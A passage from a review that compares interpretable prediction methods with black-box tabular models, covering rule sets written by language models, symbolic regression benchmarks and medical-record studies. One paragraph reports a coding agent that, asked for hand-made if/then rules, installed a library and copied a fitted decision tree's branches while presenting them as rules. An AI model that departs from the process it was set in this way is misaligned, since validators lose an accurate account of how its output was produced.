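where y is +1 for a positive case and −1 for a negative one, and the software rescales all the weights so that they sum to 1. To make a prediction, it adds the α of every rule that covers the case to a default score. A total above zero means "positive".

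Kumar and colleagues print the details of a round on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The printed weights imply that 60 of the 250 training cases were high earners. At the start, every case has a weight of 0.004, so the default score is ½ ln(0.242/0.762) = −0.573. After the first reweighting, each high earner has a weight of 0.0083 and each other person 0.0026, so each group has about half the total weight.

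The language model could try out up to six tests and see p and q for each. It returned this rule: married, with at least a bachelor's degree, working at least 40 hours a week, and aged 30 or over. The rule covers 17 high earners and 6 others, so p is 0.1413 and q is 0.0158, and

α = ½ ln(0.1433/0.0178) = 1.04

The software accepts a rule if √p − √q is larger than the same difference for the two classes as a whole. Otherwise, it adjusts the default score instead. Here the difference is 0.250, compared with 0.002, so the software keeps the rule. The weights of the 17 high earners that the rule caught shrink to about a third, and those of the 6 false alarms almost triple. After rescaling, each of the 43 high earners that the rule missed weighs 0.0089 and each false alarm weighs 0.0080, so both groups are likely to appear in the next prompt.

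A person the rule covers now scores −0.57 + 1.04 = 0.47, and everyone else scores −0.57. The model makes 49 mistakes on the 250 cases, compared with 60 for the default alone.

The language model had also tried a rule that was better than this one by SLIPPER's measure. That rule, capital gains above $7,000, covered 12 high earners and nobody else, and would have scored 0.316. The model may have passed it over because the prompt specified rules that cover large groups.

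### CLIPPER against discrete search

The main experiment used eight prediction tasks: income, response to a bank's marketing, college attendance, reoffending, loan repayment, stroke, customers leaving a telephone company, and whether water is safe to drink. Each task had a fixed test set, and Kumar and colleagues repeated every run with ten random seeds, each giving a different training set. They had finalised the prompts beforehand using ten other datasets. The language model was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which is small and cheap.

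When both methods built each rule from 100 sampled cases, CLIPPER had the lower average error at all nine training sizes. With 1,200 training cases, its error was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for discrete search. (Averages at this size leave out the college task, which has too few cases.) But discrete search can also use all the training cases, and the table gives the average error on the seven larger tasks when it does. The "hints" list the best single test for each column. Discrete search computes them from all the data, and CLIPPER adds them to the prompt.

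| Training cases | CLIPPER | CLIPPER with hints | Discrete search on all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24.8% | 25.1% | 26.2% |
| 250 | 23.2% | 23.2% | 23.9% |
| 600 | 22.8% | 22.3% | 22.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.5% | 21.7% | 22.0% |
| 2,000 | 22.4% | 21.6% | 21.3% |

The language model helps most when data are scarce. It falls behind somewhere above 500 cases without hints, and only at 2,000 with them. Adding more cases to the prompt didn't help, apparently because the language model counts badly in long tables.

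These differences are small, and a model can have a low error rate and still be useless. On the stroke task, many methods have an error of exactly 4.9%, which is what a model would get by predicting that nobody will have a stroke. The experiment also compared only interpretable models, so it doesn't measure the accuracy gap between them and black-box models.

The rule sets were usually short. Across CLIPPER's versions and the training sizes, the median set had between 4.5 and 13.5 rules, though one version produced sets of 1 to 74 rules at the largest size. Building the set rule by rule gave an error of 22.4% at 1,200 cases, compared with 24.8% when Kumar and colleagues asked for a complete classifier in one go with the same tools. The choice of language model mattered less. Six models, one of them small enough to run on modest hardware, had results within 1.5 points of each other.

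Kumar and colleagues tested how much the language model relied on prior knowledge by replacing the names of datasets, columns, categories and classes with arbitrary labels. At 250 cases, its average error across all eight tasks rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. Discrete search, which doesn't use names, had an average error of 23.1% on the same tasks. The language model's rules were therefore more accurate than those from discrete search only when it was given the original names.

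### Rules for text

CLIPPER's lead was much larger on text, where knowledge of language helps most. On five tasks, two on spam and three on the sentiment of reviews, its error with 750 training cases was 14.8%, compared with 26.0% for discrete search. Part of this lead came from CLIPPER's use of regular expressions, which are patterns such as "a number followed by *year-old*", while discrete search could only test whether a word was present. Under the same restriction, CLIPPER's error rose only to 16.4%.

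Discrete search also outperformed CLIPPER on some text tasks. In one, a model had to read a patient's notes and choose which of 55 medical calculators a doctor would need. CLIPPER was more accurate with a few hundred notes, but with 3,302 notes discrete search was correct 30.9% of the time and CLIPPER 28.5%.

Simple text patterns are already used in oversight. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used them instead of an AI judge to sort AI agents' messages into basic types, such as questions and replies, but used an AI classifier to sort the messages by project.

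### Choosing among five programs

Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, used a simpler procedure. They gave a language model 100 labelled examples and asked for a short Python function that explains them. They repeated this up to five times, tested each function on a validation set of another 100 examples, and kept the one with the fewest errors. They never showed the language model the validation results.

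Most of their 13 main tasks have an exact rule that a short program can express. In ten-bit parity, for example, each input is a string of 100 zeros and ones, and the label depends on whether the number of ones at ten secret positions is odd. About 17 trillion sets of ten positions are possible. A guess with nine of the ten positions right is no more accurate than a coin toss, so a method that improves its answer gradually gets no signal that it is close. Neural networks that Singhal and colleagues trained on the 200 examples scored between 48.6% and 54.3% on the four parity tasks, where guessing gives 50%. Another network scored 50.7% on ten-bit parity after training on 100,000 examples. Genetic programming, which also depends on gradual improvement, reached 54.0%.

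With GPT-5-Thinking as the language model, the selected programs were 100% correct on all four parity tasks and on ten of the 13 tasks overall. The model needed to run code while it worked. Without this ability, accuracy on ten-bit parity was 50.4%. In one logged run, the model treated each example as an equation for whether the sum of the secret bits is odd or even, and solved the equations together with standard algebra, which may explain why it needed code. Its contribution was to recognise which known method applied. When Singhal and colleagues asked the same model, with the same tools, to label new strings directly, it was right only 79% of the time. No method could predict labels from SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output looks random.

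The results were much less dramatic on five ordinary tabular datasets. The programs averaged 80.7% accuracy, compared with 81.2% for TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on tables. They were the most accurate method on one dataset and within two percentage points of the best on the other four. No short rule exactly predicts income or diabetes, or most of the outcomes that overseers care about. The parity results are therefore poor evidence about medicine or credit, but the tabular results are encouraging for such small training sets.

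Selection on a separate validation set gives an overseer a guarantee that doesn't depend on trusting the language model. By a standard inequality that Singhal and colleagues use, if k programs compete on m validation cases, then with 95% probability every program's true error is within

√(ln(2k/0.05)/(2m))

of its validation error. For five programs and 100 cases this margin is 16 percentage points, too wide for most purposes. For one finished program and 10,000 new cases, it is 1.4 points. The guarantee requires that the language model has never seen the cases.

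### New risks for the overseer

That condition is hard to verify, because language models train on much of the public internet. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt (2024) found that language models had memorised many popular tabular datasets word for word, and that they made better predictions on datasets from their training data than on newer ones. Several of CLIPPER's eight tasks use well-known public data. Replacing the column names doesn't rule out memorisation, because the numbers in the rows stayed the same and a model might have memorised them. Singhal and colleagues disguised their tabular data more thoroughly, by randomly rescaling and shifting every column.

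Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on one text dataset whose labels appeared after the language model's training ended. The task was to identify economics papers that use machine learning. CLIPPER's error was 6.9%, compared with 8.4% for discrete search, a far smaller lead than on the older text datasets. When CLIPPER could only test for single words, its error was 9.0%, worse than discrete search. The language model's memory of the older datasets may have inflated the earlier results, or a few telltale words may be enough for this task. A hospital or bank can avoid the question of memory by testing the program on its own unpublished records.

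Another risk is code that sounds plausible but has little basis in the data. In a later round on the income data, the language model proposed a rule with the comment "targeting highly committed (40+ hours) married exec-managerial staff". An expert might write such a comment, but the rule failed the acceptance test. *ScaFE* helps guard against invented features by discarding any that can't be traced to a passage in a source, though a well-sourced feature can still be useless for prediction. An auditor can delete the comments and count, on new cases, how many people each rule covers and how often it is right.

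The program may also come from a different process than the developer intended. Kumar and colleagues gave the same tasks to general-purpose coding agents, language models that can work on their own and install software, and asked for short lists of if/then rules. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent running OpenAI's Sol model installed a standard machine-learning library. In one of these runs, it fitted a decision tree to credit data and copied out its branches as rules. When Kumar and colleagues banned this, the agent's average error on the seven larger tasks rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The copied rules were good, so someone who only has to judge the program may not mind, but a validator who must approve the training procedure would need the agent's logs. Fixing the random seed isn't enough to reproduce a CLIPPER run, because the language model can return different code each time.

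A restriction stated in a prompt is weaker than one enforced by a grammar. CLIPPER's prompt specifies a single chain of tests, but the software that runs the rules also accepts other Python code. An overseer who wants to allow only certain operations should require a parser that rejects everything else.

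## Accuracy on general tabular benchmarks

Symbolic regression is one of the most accurate interpretable methods for predicting numbers from ordinary data tables. It is less clear how far it trails the best neural networks, because few researchers have tested both on the same real-world datasets.

### Symbolic regression against other interpretable models

Billa and colleagues ran what they believe is the largest comparison of interpretable models, using 137 regression datasets and 79 yes-or-no classification datasets from the public collection PMLB. They removed synthetic datasets because many of these come from exact physics equations, which would have favoured methods that can reproduce such equations. They count 16 methods, nine for regression and seven for classification, but four are counted twice because they appear in both groups.

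PySR represented symbolic regression. Its rivals on the regression datasets were:

- explainable boosting machines (EBMs), which are additive models that build the curve for each input by boosting
- IGANN, an additive model that uses small neural networks to draw its curves
- polynomial regression with a penalty that removes weak terms
- decision trees with at most six levels
- k-nearest neighbours, which averages the outcomes of the most similar past cases
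- three kinds of linear model.

Billa and colleagues tried up to 50 settings for each method on each split of a dataset, then gave the final model at most 300 seconds to train on one processor core.

EBMs had the best average rank in R², and a statistical test on the ranks put them in a group of their own. PySR, IGANN and polynomial regression formed the next group. But when Billa and colleagues compared the methods in pairs, taking into account the size of the differences in R², they found no significant difference between EBMs and PySR. The two results can differ because average rank ignores how much better one method is than another. If EBMs scored 0.01 higher than PySR on six of ten datasets and 0.05 lower on the other four, they would have the better average rank but the lower average R².

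A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two methods are equally accurate. The tuning may also have lowered the EBMs' accuracy, since it allowed at most 200 rounds of boosting and two interactions between inputs. Such limits can change a ranking. IGANN could beat EBMs in the earlier study that introduced it, and Billa and colleagues attribute this to that study's ban on interactions in the EBMs.

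### Rows, columns and unfamiliar outcomes

To find out when each method does well, Billa and colleagues sorted the regression datasets into thirds by properties such as size and ranked the methods within each third. PySR did exceptionally well on datasets with few rows, but its rank fell as the number of rows increased.

Raising PySR's time limit from 300 to 900 seconds hardly changed its accuracy on ten of the larger datasets, which Billa and colleagues picked at random. They tried this because PySR has to evaluate every candidate formula on every row, which slows the search on large datasets. They also noticed that the chosen formulas stayed short however many rows there were. PySR finds a Pareto front of formulas and then picks one by a rule that penalises complexity. They think this rule is too strict for large datasets, which could support longer formulas. That is plausible, but they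 didn't test it by picking longer formulas from the same fronts. If they are right, a developer could recover some of the lost accuracy by choosing a longer formula, though it would take longer to read.

PySR also did well where a straight-line model fitted badly. More surprisingly, it held up when there were many inputs, which hurt EBMs, IGANN, decision trees and especially k-nearest neighbours. The number of possible formulas grows very quickly with the number of inputs, but PySR can first choose a few inputs and search only formulas that use those. In this study, tuning could set the number of inputs anywhere from two to twelve. An auditor should also ask how the software dropped the other inputs, because the formula doesn't show this.

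Billa and colleagues then tested the models on outcomes unlike those in the training data. They divided each regression dataset into quarters by outcome and tested on each quarter after training on the other three. When the highest quarter is held out, a model has to predict values above any in its training data. A decision tree can't, because each of its predictions is an average of training outcomes. Decision trees and polynomial regression fell in the rankings, while EBMs, PySR and IGANN stayed at the top. The results are only ranks, so even the best model may have predicted badly.

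Billa and colleagues set PySR to search for the full 300 seconds it was allowed. Linear regression, decision trees and k-nearest neighbours trained quickly. IGANN was the slowest of the methods without a fixed training time. The extra minutes matter little to a hospital or bank that retrains a model a few times a year, though tuning multiplies them because it requires repeated training.

On the classification datasets, EBMs had a slight lead, a simple method called naive Bayes was clearly worst, and the results of the other five overlapped too much to rank them. None of the data properties reliably predicted which method would perform best. One of the seven, GOSDT, searches for the smallest accurate decision tree. It produced smaller trees than the ordinary tree-building method with nearly the same accuracy, but took about 100 times as long.

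This study includes no black-box models, so it can't measure the accuracy gap with them. IGANN contains neural networks, but only to draw curves that a person can inspect. The study also used symbolic regression only to predict numbers, whereas many decisions that need oversight are yes-or-no, such as whether to approve a loan.

### What SRBench found in 2021

The 2025 edition of SRBench covers only symbolic methods, but the original comparison was wider. *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021) tested 14 symbolic methods and seven other machine-learning methods on 252 regression problems. The seven included two kinds of boosted trees (XGBoost and LightGBM), random forests and a simple neural network. Operon, a symbolic method, was the most accurate of all the methods on the 122 problems with no known formula.

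The choice of problems helped it. As mentioned earlier, 62 of the 122 are variants of a single artificial problem, which the statistician Jerome Friedman devised:

y = 10 sin(π x₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

The variants differ in how many rows and irrelevant inputs they have and in how much noise. In all of them, a short formula gives the best possible predictions, which favors methods that search for formulas. Hospital and bank data probably don't have this property.

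In *Alleviating Overfitting in Transformation-Interaction-Rational Symbolic Regression with Multi-Objective Optimization*, de França analysed the benchmark's Friedman problems separately from the other 60. On the Friedman problems, Operon had a median R² above 0.95, while most of the 15 leading methods were between 0.85 and 0.90. On the other problems, the 15 leading methods were so close that their differences were not statistically significant. Operon was among the five most accurate methods on 88% of the Friedman problems, but on about 42% of the others.

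So neither symbolic nor black-box methods lead on the more realistic half. Ortega and colleagues found something similar when they added random symbolic boosting to the 2021 results. Its R² on the 122 problems did not differ significantly from that of XGBoost or LightGBM. However, the method's formulas are too long to read, so this result doesn't help an overseer.

The 2021 comparison also has limits that favour neither side. Its models were trained on at most 10,000 rows, and it predates the neural networks that now perform best on tabular data. Results on general benchmarks may not carry over to specialised fields. Aldeia cites a test of 12 symbolic methods on 28 cosmology datasets, where most of the methods did poorly.

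### Very small datasets

Having few rows helps PySR relative to its rivals, but it also makes symbolic regression unreliable unless something keeps the formulas short. De França tested the SRBench datasets whose rows times inputs came to at most 1,000. One was a vineyard dataset with 52 rows. In the worst of ten runs on it, de França's method reached an R² of 0.80 on the training data but below zero on the test data, which is worse than predicting the average. In the best run, it reached 0.62 on the test data. The runs differed only in their random seed and in which rows fell into the test set.

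De França then subtracted 0.01 from a formula's score for each node it contained. The worst run on the vineyard data improved to 0.04 and the best to 0.69. On US crime data with 47 rows, the worst run rose from below zero to 0.61. On several datasets, the worst run stayed below zero despite the penalty. Even so, the results fit the pattern Billa and colleagues found. A strong preference for short formulas protects against overfitting when there are a few dozen rows, and probably reduces accuracy when there are thousands.

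An auditor who receives a formula built from so little data should ask for test results from many random splits, because a single good result could easily be luck.

### The QLattice study

The best-known claim for symbolic regression on small data comes from Wilstrup and Kasak's *Symbolic regression outperforms other models for small data sets* (2021). They trained a symbolic regression tool called the QLattice and several standard methods on sets of 250 rows. The QLattice had the best held-out R² in 132 of 240 cases, and the runner-up, random forest, had the best in 37.

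Both researchers had a stake in the result. They also co-wrote the paper that introduced the QLattice's method, according to the references in Billa and colleagues, and Wilstrup co-founded Abzu, which sells the tool. Aldeia and colleagues list the QLattice as closed-source software, so an outside validator can read its formulas but not the code that finds them. Billa and colleagues warn that researchers often compare methods while introducing one of their own, which can unintentionally bias the results.

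The study still deserves some weight, because Billa and colleagues, who had no stake in PySR, also found that symbolic regression does best with few rows. But the number of wins doesn't show how large they were, and random forests are no longer the strongest competing method.

### Tabular foundation models

For years boosted trees were the strongest general method for tables. Their main challengers now are tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables. The best known is the TabPFN series, which is pretrained on synthetic tables. Given the labelled rows and new cases from a problem, TabPFN predicts the missing outcomes in one pass without changing its weights. It is harder to audit than an ordinary neural network because each prediction depends on all the labelled rows as well as the pretrained weights.

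*TabArena* (2025) compared 16 newer and older models on 51 datasets, selected from 1,053 to represent real-world problems, in about 25 million runs. On small and medium-sized data, the best neural networks, including foundation models, matched or beat boosted trees. Combining several trained models often improved accuracy greatly, an advantage lost by using a single readable formula.

*TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that the model of that name, without any tuning, beat existing methods on the TabArena datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 inputs. On all the datasets, with up to 100,000 rows, it was the best model at default settings. After tuning, it also outperformed AutoGluon on the regression datasets and came close to it on classification. AutoGluon had spent four hours training and combining many models. These are the developers' own results, but *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic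 RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026), a paper about other methods, also describes TabPFN's accuracy on small to moderate datasets as state of the art.

### The present gap by sample size

Nobody seems to have published a broad comparison of short formulas with TabPFN on real-world tables, so any estimate of the accuracy gap has to rely on narrower and less direct evidence.

The accuracy gap looks small at around 200 rows, at least for classification. Singhal and colleagues' short programs, described earlier, trailed TabPFN by an average of only half a percentage point on five tabular datasets. Five datasets are too few for a firm conclusion, but unlike the QLattice study, this one makes a direct comparison with a current type of competing model.

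For datasets of a few hundred to 10,000 rows, the best evidence comparing symbolic regression with TabPFN is indirect and relies on EBMs. TabArena tests EBMs, as *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) shows, but not symbolic regression. TabPFN-2.5 beat the other methods on TabArena at these sizes, and EBMs ranked above PySR in Billa and colleagues' study, so PySR would probably trail TabPFN too. This indirect comparison gives no estimate of the gap, because the two studies used different datasets and tuned their EBMs differently.

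The accuracy gap is probably wider above 10,000 rows. TabPFN-2.5 remained the best default model at that size, while PySR falls behind even other interpretable models as datasets grow. Nobody has measured how much of the lost accuracy longer formulas would recover.

There is even less direct evidence for classification. Ortega and colleagues compared random symbolic boosting with 31 other methods on the TALENT benchmark. It ranked 11th on the 120 yes-or-no problems, below XGBoost and LightGBM but above random forests and the neural network ResNet, and 13th on the 80 problems with more than two classes. With 1,000 training rows, the settings for yes-or-no problems allow about 253 random trees per round for 200 rounds, so a full training run produces about 50,000 trees, far too many to read. The result is therefore an upper limit on what readable formulas could achieve with this method, and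 it is already below boosted trees.

Hoo, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *WEIGHTS & CACHES*, asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to write the weights of a small teaching version of TabPFN without any data or training. Astra filled in 0.42% of the weights and left the rest at zero. This produced a form of naive Bayes classifier, which estimates the probability of each class from each input separately and then combines the estimates. On 20 TabArena datasets, it had an average AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.876 for the same network after normal pretraining. Its log loss, which also penalises inaccurate probabilities, was 0.397, compared with 0.312 (lower is better).

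A method that can be described in one sentence therefore ranked cases nearly as well as a pretrained network, but its probabilities were noticeably worse, which matters wherever a decision depends on a fixed threshold. The full-sized TabPFN models would presumably have a larger lead.

### Where an exact formula exists

Symbolic regression can far outperform the best neural networks when a short formula produced the data. *TabularMath* (2026) turns mathematical word problems into tables, where each row contains different numbers for the same problem and the outcome is the correct answer. In the hardest test, the methods trained on the 102 rows with the lowest answers and then predicted higher ones. On 100 school-level problems, PySR got 76.1% of the answers exactly right and TabPFN-2.5 got 7.8%. PySR received only each problem's main numbers, which may have made its search easier.

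On 33 problems, TabPFN had an R² above 0.8 but fewer than a fifth of its answers were correct. For a risk score in medicine or lending, close predictions are usually enough, so this test exaggerates the practical advantage of formulas. At least one symbolic method found the exact answer to each linear, multiplicative, quadratic and rational problem, but for 23 of the 49 problems of other kinds, none did.

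Hoo and colleagues found a similar weakness in the newer TabPFN-3.5. On noise-free tables where the outcome was the product of five or six inputs, some positive and some negative, its R² was about zero with both 256 and 512 rows. The network estimated the size of each product correctly but not its sign, so it gave weight to both the positive and the negative value, and their average was close to zero.

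A formula for the product of five inputs has only nine nodes, but the study did not test whether symbolic regression would find it. If the inputs' signs are random, the product of four inputs is uncorrelated with the product of all five, so a gradual search would have the same difficulty that genetic programming had on the parity tasks.

GPT-6 Astra traced the weakness to information about the signs that was present in the network's early layers but lost in later ones, and fixed it by editing the weights to carry that information through. R² rose to at least 0.991 on new tables, while the average error on TabArena increased by only 0.08%. An advantage of symbolic models over today's neural networks may therefore disappear with the next version of those networks.

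### Properties of the data that change the gap

The table separates comparisons with black-box models from comparisons with other interpretable models, because a method that beats an EBM may not beat TabPFN. The effect of noise depends on the field, and credit and criminal justice are the clearest examples.

| Property of the data | Effect on symbolic models | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| About 200 rows | Small gap to black-box models | Short programs averaged 80.7% accuracy and TabPFN 81.2% on five datasets |
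| A few dozen rows and no penalty on length | Unreliable, sometimes useless | On the vineyard data, the worst run in de França's test had an R² of 0.80 in training and below zero on new data |
| Many rows | Lose ground to other interpretable models, and probably more to black-box ones | PySR fell in the rankings of Billa and colleagues as rows increased, and three times the search time hardly helped |
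| Many inputs | Gain on other interpretable models | EBMs, IGANN and decision trees became less accurate, while PySR stayed relatively stable |
| A strongly nonlinear relationship | Gain on linear models | PySR excelled on the third of datasets that a linear model fitted worst |
| One input closely related to the outcome | Little difference between interpretable methods | All nine regression methods performed similarly |
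| An exact formula, with outcomes beyond the training range | Far ahead of TabPFN | In *TabularMath*, PySR got 76.1% of answers right and TabPFN-2.5 got 7.8% |

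## Accuracy on medical records

General benchmarks rarely test a readable formula and a strong black-box model on the same data, but medical researchers do so more often. In the clearest example, researchers have tested how well a formula, a program written by a language model and a random forest identify treatment-resistant hypertension in the same 300 patients. The forest was the most accurate, but the formula was just as accurate as the forest on easier diagnoses from the same records.

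### Resistant hypertension in 1,200 records

Resistant hypertension can be a sign of primary aldosteronism, a treatable hormone disorder. *Endocrine society 2025 diagnostic criteria increase primary aldosteronism detection in hypertensive patients* puts the disorder's prevalence at 9.4% among people with high blood pressure and up to 29% among those with resistant hypertension. Yet doctors test fewer than 3% of the patients who qualify, according to the review *Primary Aldosteronism*. A model that finds these patients in the records could prompt doctors to order the test.

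La Cava and colleagues used the records of 1,200 primary-care patients in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. A physician read each chart and decided who had resistant hypertension. Patients qualified if they took four kinds of blood-pressure drug, or if they took three kinds and still had several high readings without another explanation, such as missed doses. Those who already had heart failure or chronic kidney disease did not qualify. The models had to reproduce these judgments from 331 numbers per patient, including average blood pressure, laboratory results and the number of visits while on three drugs.

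After excluding one patient, La Cava and colleagues trained on 899 patients and held out 300 for testing. The test set combined a random sample of 200 patients with 100 whom hand-written expert rules had flagged for resistant hypertension or for high blood pressure with low potassium. At the 7.5% prevalence they assume for primary care, the random sample would contain about 15 cases, so most of the 73 cases in the test set must come from the flagged group. This probably makes the test easier than ordinary practice.

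### The formula against the forest

In 2025, Aldeia and colleagues tested programs written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on the same patients. The table shows both studies' results on the 300 held-out patients, where random guessing would give an AUPRC of 0.24.

| Model | AUPRC in 2023 (95% interval) | AUPRC in 2025 (90% interval) | Size in 2023 | Size in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEAT formula | 0.78 (0.69–0.85) | 0.80 (0.71–0.87) | 11 | 44 |
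| GPT-4o program, tuned | – | 0.85 (0.78–0.91) | – | 59 |
| Random forest | 0.90 (0.84–0.94) | 0.90 (0.84–0.94) | 119,760 | 5,539 |

The intervals show how much each score would probably vary with a different sample of patients. In 2023, the intervals for the formula and the forest barely overlapped. Both models were tested on the same patients, so a better check would be to resample those patients many times and recompute the difference between the models' scores each time. Neither paper reports this check.

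In cross-validation on the training patients, the forest scored 0.75, 0.06 more than FEAT. La Cava and colleagues cite this gap when they argue that the formula's readability outweighs its lower accuracy, but the gap on the test set was twice as large.

The forest probably scored higher because it used combinations of variables that neither the formula nor logistic regression captured. The formula's shortness may not be the main reason it scored lower, since a logistic regression with a weight on each of the 331 variables also scored 0.78. FEAT did find longer formulas with terms related to heart failure and kidney disease, which the final formula lacks, but rejected them because they did worse on the validation data. La Cava and colleagues think it might have kept them with more training cases.

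The objective may matter too. FEAT minimised a balanced log loss, which gives the rare cases as much total weight as the common ones. The formula and the forest were about equal on that measure.

The formula caught 62% of resistant hypertension cases in the random part of the test set, compared with 82% in the training data at the same threshold. The random sample had only about 15 cases, so three patients could account for the drop. La Cava and colleagues estimate that 70% of the formula's flags would be correct in primary care. Among 1,000 primary care patients, 75 would have resistant hypertension. The formula would flag about 66 patients, 46 of them correctly, and miss 29 cases. If a fifth of patients with resistant hypertension have primary aldosteronism, as La Cava and colleagues assume, about one flagged patient in seven would have it.

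### Why the two papers disagree on size

FEAT's formula has two reported sizes because La Cava and colleagues counted the split points and end points in its small trees, while Aldeia and colleagues counted every operation, constant and variable.

The two sizes reported for the forest are harder to reconcile, because both teams counted the nodes in all its trees. The totals would fit forests of 2,100 and 100 trees with 55 to 57 nodes each, the largest and smallest forests both teams tried, but forests that different would be very unlikely to have identical scores. The scores' intervals are also identical, but one paper calls them 95% intervals and the other 90%, so one label is probably wrong.

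FEAT's score changed because Aldeia and colleagues retyped the formula in Python from a figure in the 2023 paper. Small rounding differences could move a few patients up or down the ranking, which would be enough to change the AUPRC by 0.02.

### The program by GPT-4o

Aldeia and colleagues gave GPT-4o a definition of resistant hypertension and a short list of variables that experts considered relevant, and asked it to write a Python function. The first program assigned a probability of 1 to patients with at least two high blood pressure readings while on three drugs, or at least two visits while on four or more. Everyone else got 0. The program's AUPRC on the training data was 0.54.

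The software then gave GPT-4o the program's scores, along with up to ten false alarms and ten missed cases, and asked for a better version. It repeated this for up to ten rounds. The second version had an AUPRC of 0.56 but missed 84% of cases, and the third had 0.60 and missed 40%. The final program scored 0.79 on the test set. A numerical optimiser then adjusted its constants to fit the training data, which raised the test score to 0.85.

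Aldeia and colleagues ran each setup 50 times, with ten random seeds on each of five splits of the training data, and this program was the best from any round of any run. They chose it without using the test set, so the selection didn't inflate its test score. But someone who runs GPT-4o once should expect a worse program. In cross-validation, FEAT was more accurate on average. La Cava and colleagues had selected FEAT's formula less aggressively. They ran FEAT ten times, dropped the least accurate quarter of the formulas and took the smallest of the rest.

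Tuning was also unreliable. GPT-4o wrote another program from only the condition's name and the full list of variables, and tuning lowered its score from 0.86 to 0.74. With intervals this wide, the results show that the best programs are roughly as accurate as FEAT's formula, and perhaps somewhat better. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current language model might write more accurate programs.

A hospital with only 200 labelled charts could not repeat the procedure as Aldeia and colleagues ran it. They present the method as needing far fewer labelled patients because GPT-4o saw at most 200 examples in a run, but the scores that guided each revision came from all the labelled training patients, and the optimiser used their labels too.

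### Easier diagnoses and unfamiliar practices

On two easier diagnoses from the same charts, FEAT matched the forest. For hypertension of any kind, FEAT had an AUPRC of 0.99 with a formula of size 18, and the forest had 1.00 with a size of 67,276. For hypertension with unexplained low potassium, both scored 0.96, with a size of 8 for FEAT and 16,256 for the forest. These diagnoses depend mostly on facts recorded directly in the chart, such as diagnosis codes and potassium results. To diagnose resistant hypertension, the physician also had to judge why the patient's blood pressure had stayed high.

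In these tests, patients from the same practices could appear in both the training and the test data. La Cava and colleagues therefore retrained the models on 70% of the practices and tested them on the other 30%. For hypertension with low potassium, every method became less accurate, but FEAT's formula scored 0.92 (0.85–0.96), compared with 0.88 (0.80–0.95) for the forest. For resistant hypertension, the forest's score fell by 0.05 and FEAT's by 0.01, which left the forest ahead by about 0.08.

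La Cava and colleagues suggest that simpler models transfer better because they overfit less. The explanation is reasonable, but the intervals overlap heavily and all the practices belong to one health system. Neither study tested the models in a different system, which might use other codes, drugs and laboratory methods.

The easier diagnoses may also become the more useful ones. According to *Primary Aldosteronism*, guidelines now recommend testing well beyond resistant hypertension, including for people with stage 2 hypertension, the more severe grade. A model for that purpose wouldn't need to make the distinction on which the forest is more accurate.

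### Time series in intensive care

La Cava and colleagues also tested FEAT on 25 tasks from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records. Each task was to recognise a condition from 17 kinds of measurement, such as heart rate, temperature and oxygen saturation, which staff had recorded repeatedly during the stay. The training set had 35,621 patients and the test set had 6,281. The black-box model was an LSTM, a recurrent neural network that processes the measurements in order and carries information forward from one step to the next.

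| Model | Average AUROC | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, up to 10 terms | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| FEAT, up to 10 terms | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| Logistic regression, up to 100 terms | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| FEAT, up to 100 terms | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| LSTM | 0.77 | 0.41 |

(The paper prints the LSTM's AUROC as 77, an obvious slip.)

FEAT can't take a series of measurements as input. Other software reduced each series to summary statistics, which gave between 1,073 and 5,976 numbers per patient depending on the task, and FEAT built its formulas from those. This can remove information about timing. Suppose two patients have the same highest heart rate, 130, and the same lowest systolic pressure, 80. In one patient, both occur in the same hour, which suggests shock, while in the other, the fast pulse comes with a fever two days before the pressure falls. A formula that uses only the maximum and the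 minimum gives the same result for both patients, but an LSTM can tell them apart.

In the hypertension study, experts had largely solved this problem in advance by creating variables such as "visits while on three drugs", which combines two histories. FEAT only had to select them. The intensive-care tasks had no such variables, and La Cava and colleagues expect that adding them would have improved some of the results.

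La Cava and colleagues didn't train a black-box model on the same summaries, so their experiment doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the summaries and how much from the formulas. Allowing 100 terms instead of 10 closed only 0.02 of the 0.05 AUROC gap, which suggests that the summaries are a large part of the problem. Few clinicians could follow a formula that long anyway. The LSTM's design came from earlier work, so newer networks may have a larger lead.

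### Triage scores that Brush recovered

Brush achieved almost perfect results on a different kind of task. In the paper that introduced Brush, Aldeia and colleagues tested whether it could identify the patients whom two bedside scores, CART and a simplified version of MEWS, class as high-risk, using 10,000 emergency-department records with 77 variables each. CART gives points for breathing rate, heart rate, diastolic pressure and age, and a total of 12 or more means high risk. The simplified MEWS uses systolic pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature, with a threshold of 3.

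Brush had an average AUPRC of 0.99 for CART and 0.95 for MEWS. Without its split nodes, which let a formula switch at a cut-off, its averages were 0.78 and 0.88. About one patient in ten was high-risk.

However, Aldeia and colleagues computed the labels from the scores' own rules, without using any record of which patients later deteriorated. The experiment therefore shows that Brush can recover a known rule from examples and ignore dozens of irrelevant variables, but it is not evidence that Brush can predict cardiac arrest or death, for which no exact rule exists.

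Even when judged only on recovering the rule, the methods ranked differently depending on the rule's form. Ordinary decision trees did better than Brush on the two high-risk tasks, as expected, since those rules consist of cut-offs. On mean arterial pressure, which is a weighted sum, the trees did poorly, while Brush and FEAT were nearly perfect.

Some Brush models had a high AUPRC but a balanced accuracy of only 0.5. Balanced accuracy averages the share of high-risk patients that a model flags and the share of other patients that it clears, so a model that flags everyone or no one gets 0.5. These models probably ranked patients well but gave nearly all of them probabilities on the same side of the threshold. Aldeia and colleagues interpret the low values as random performance, but a random ranking wouldn't have a high AUPRC. An overseer should therefore test the final yes-or-no decision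 as well as the ranking.

### Predicting the time to death or relapse

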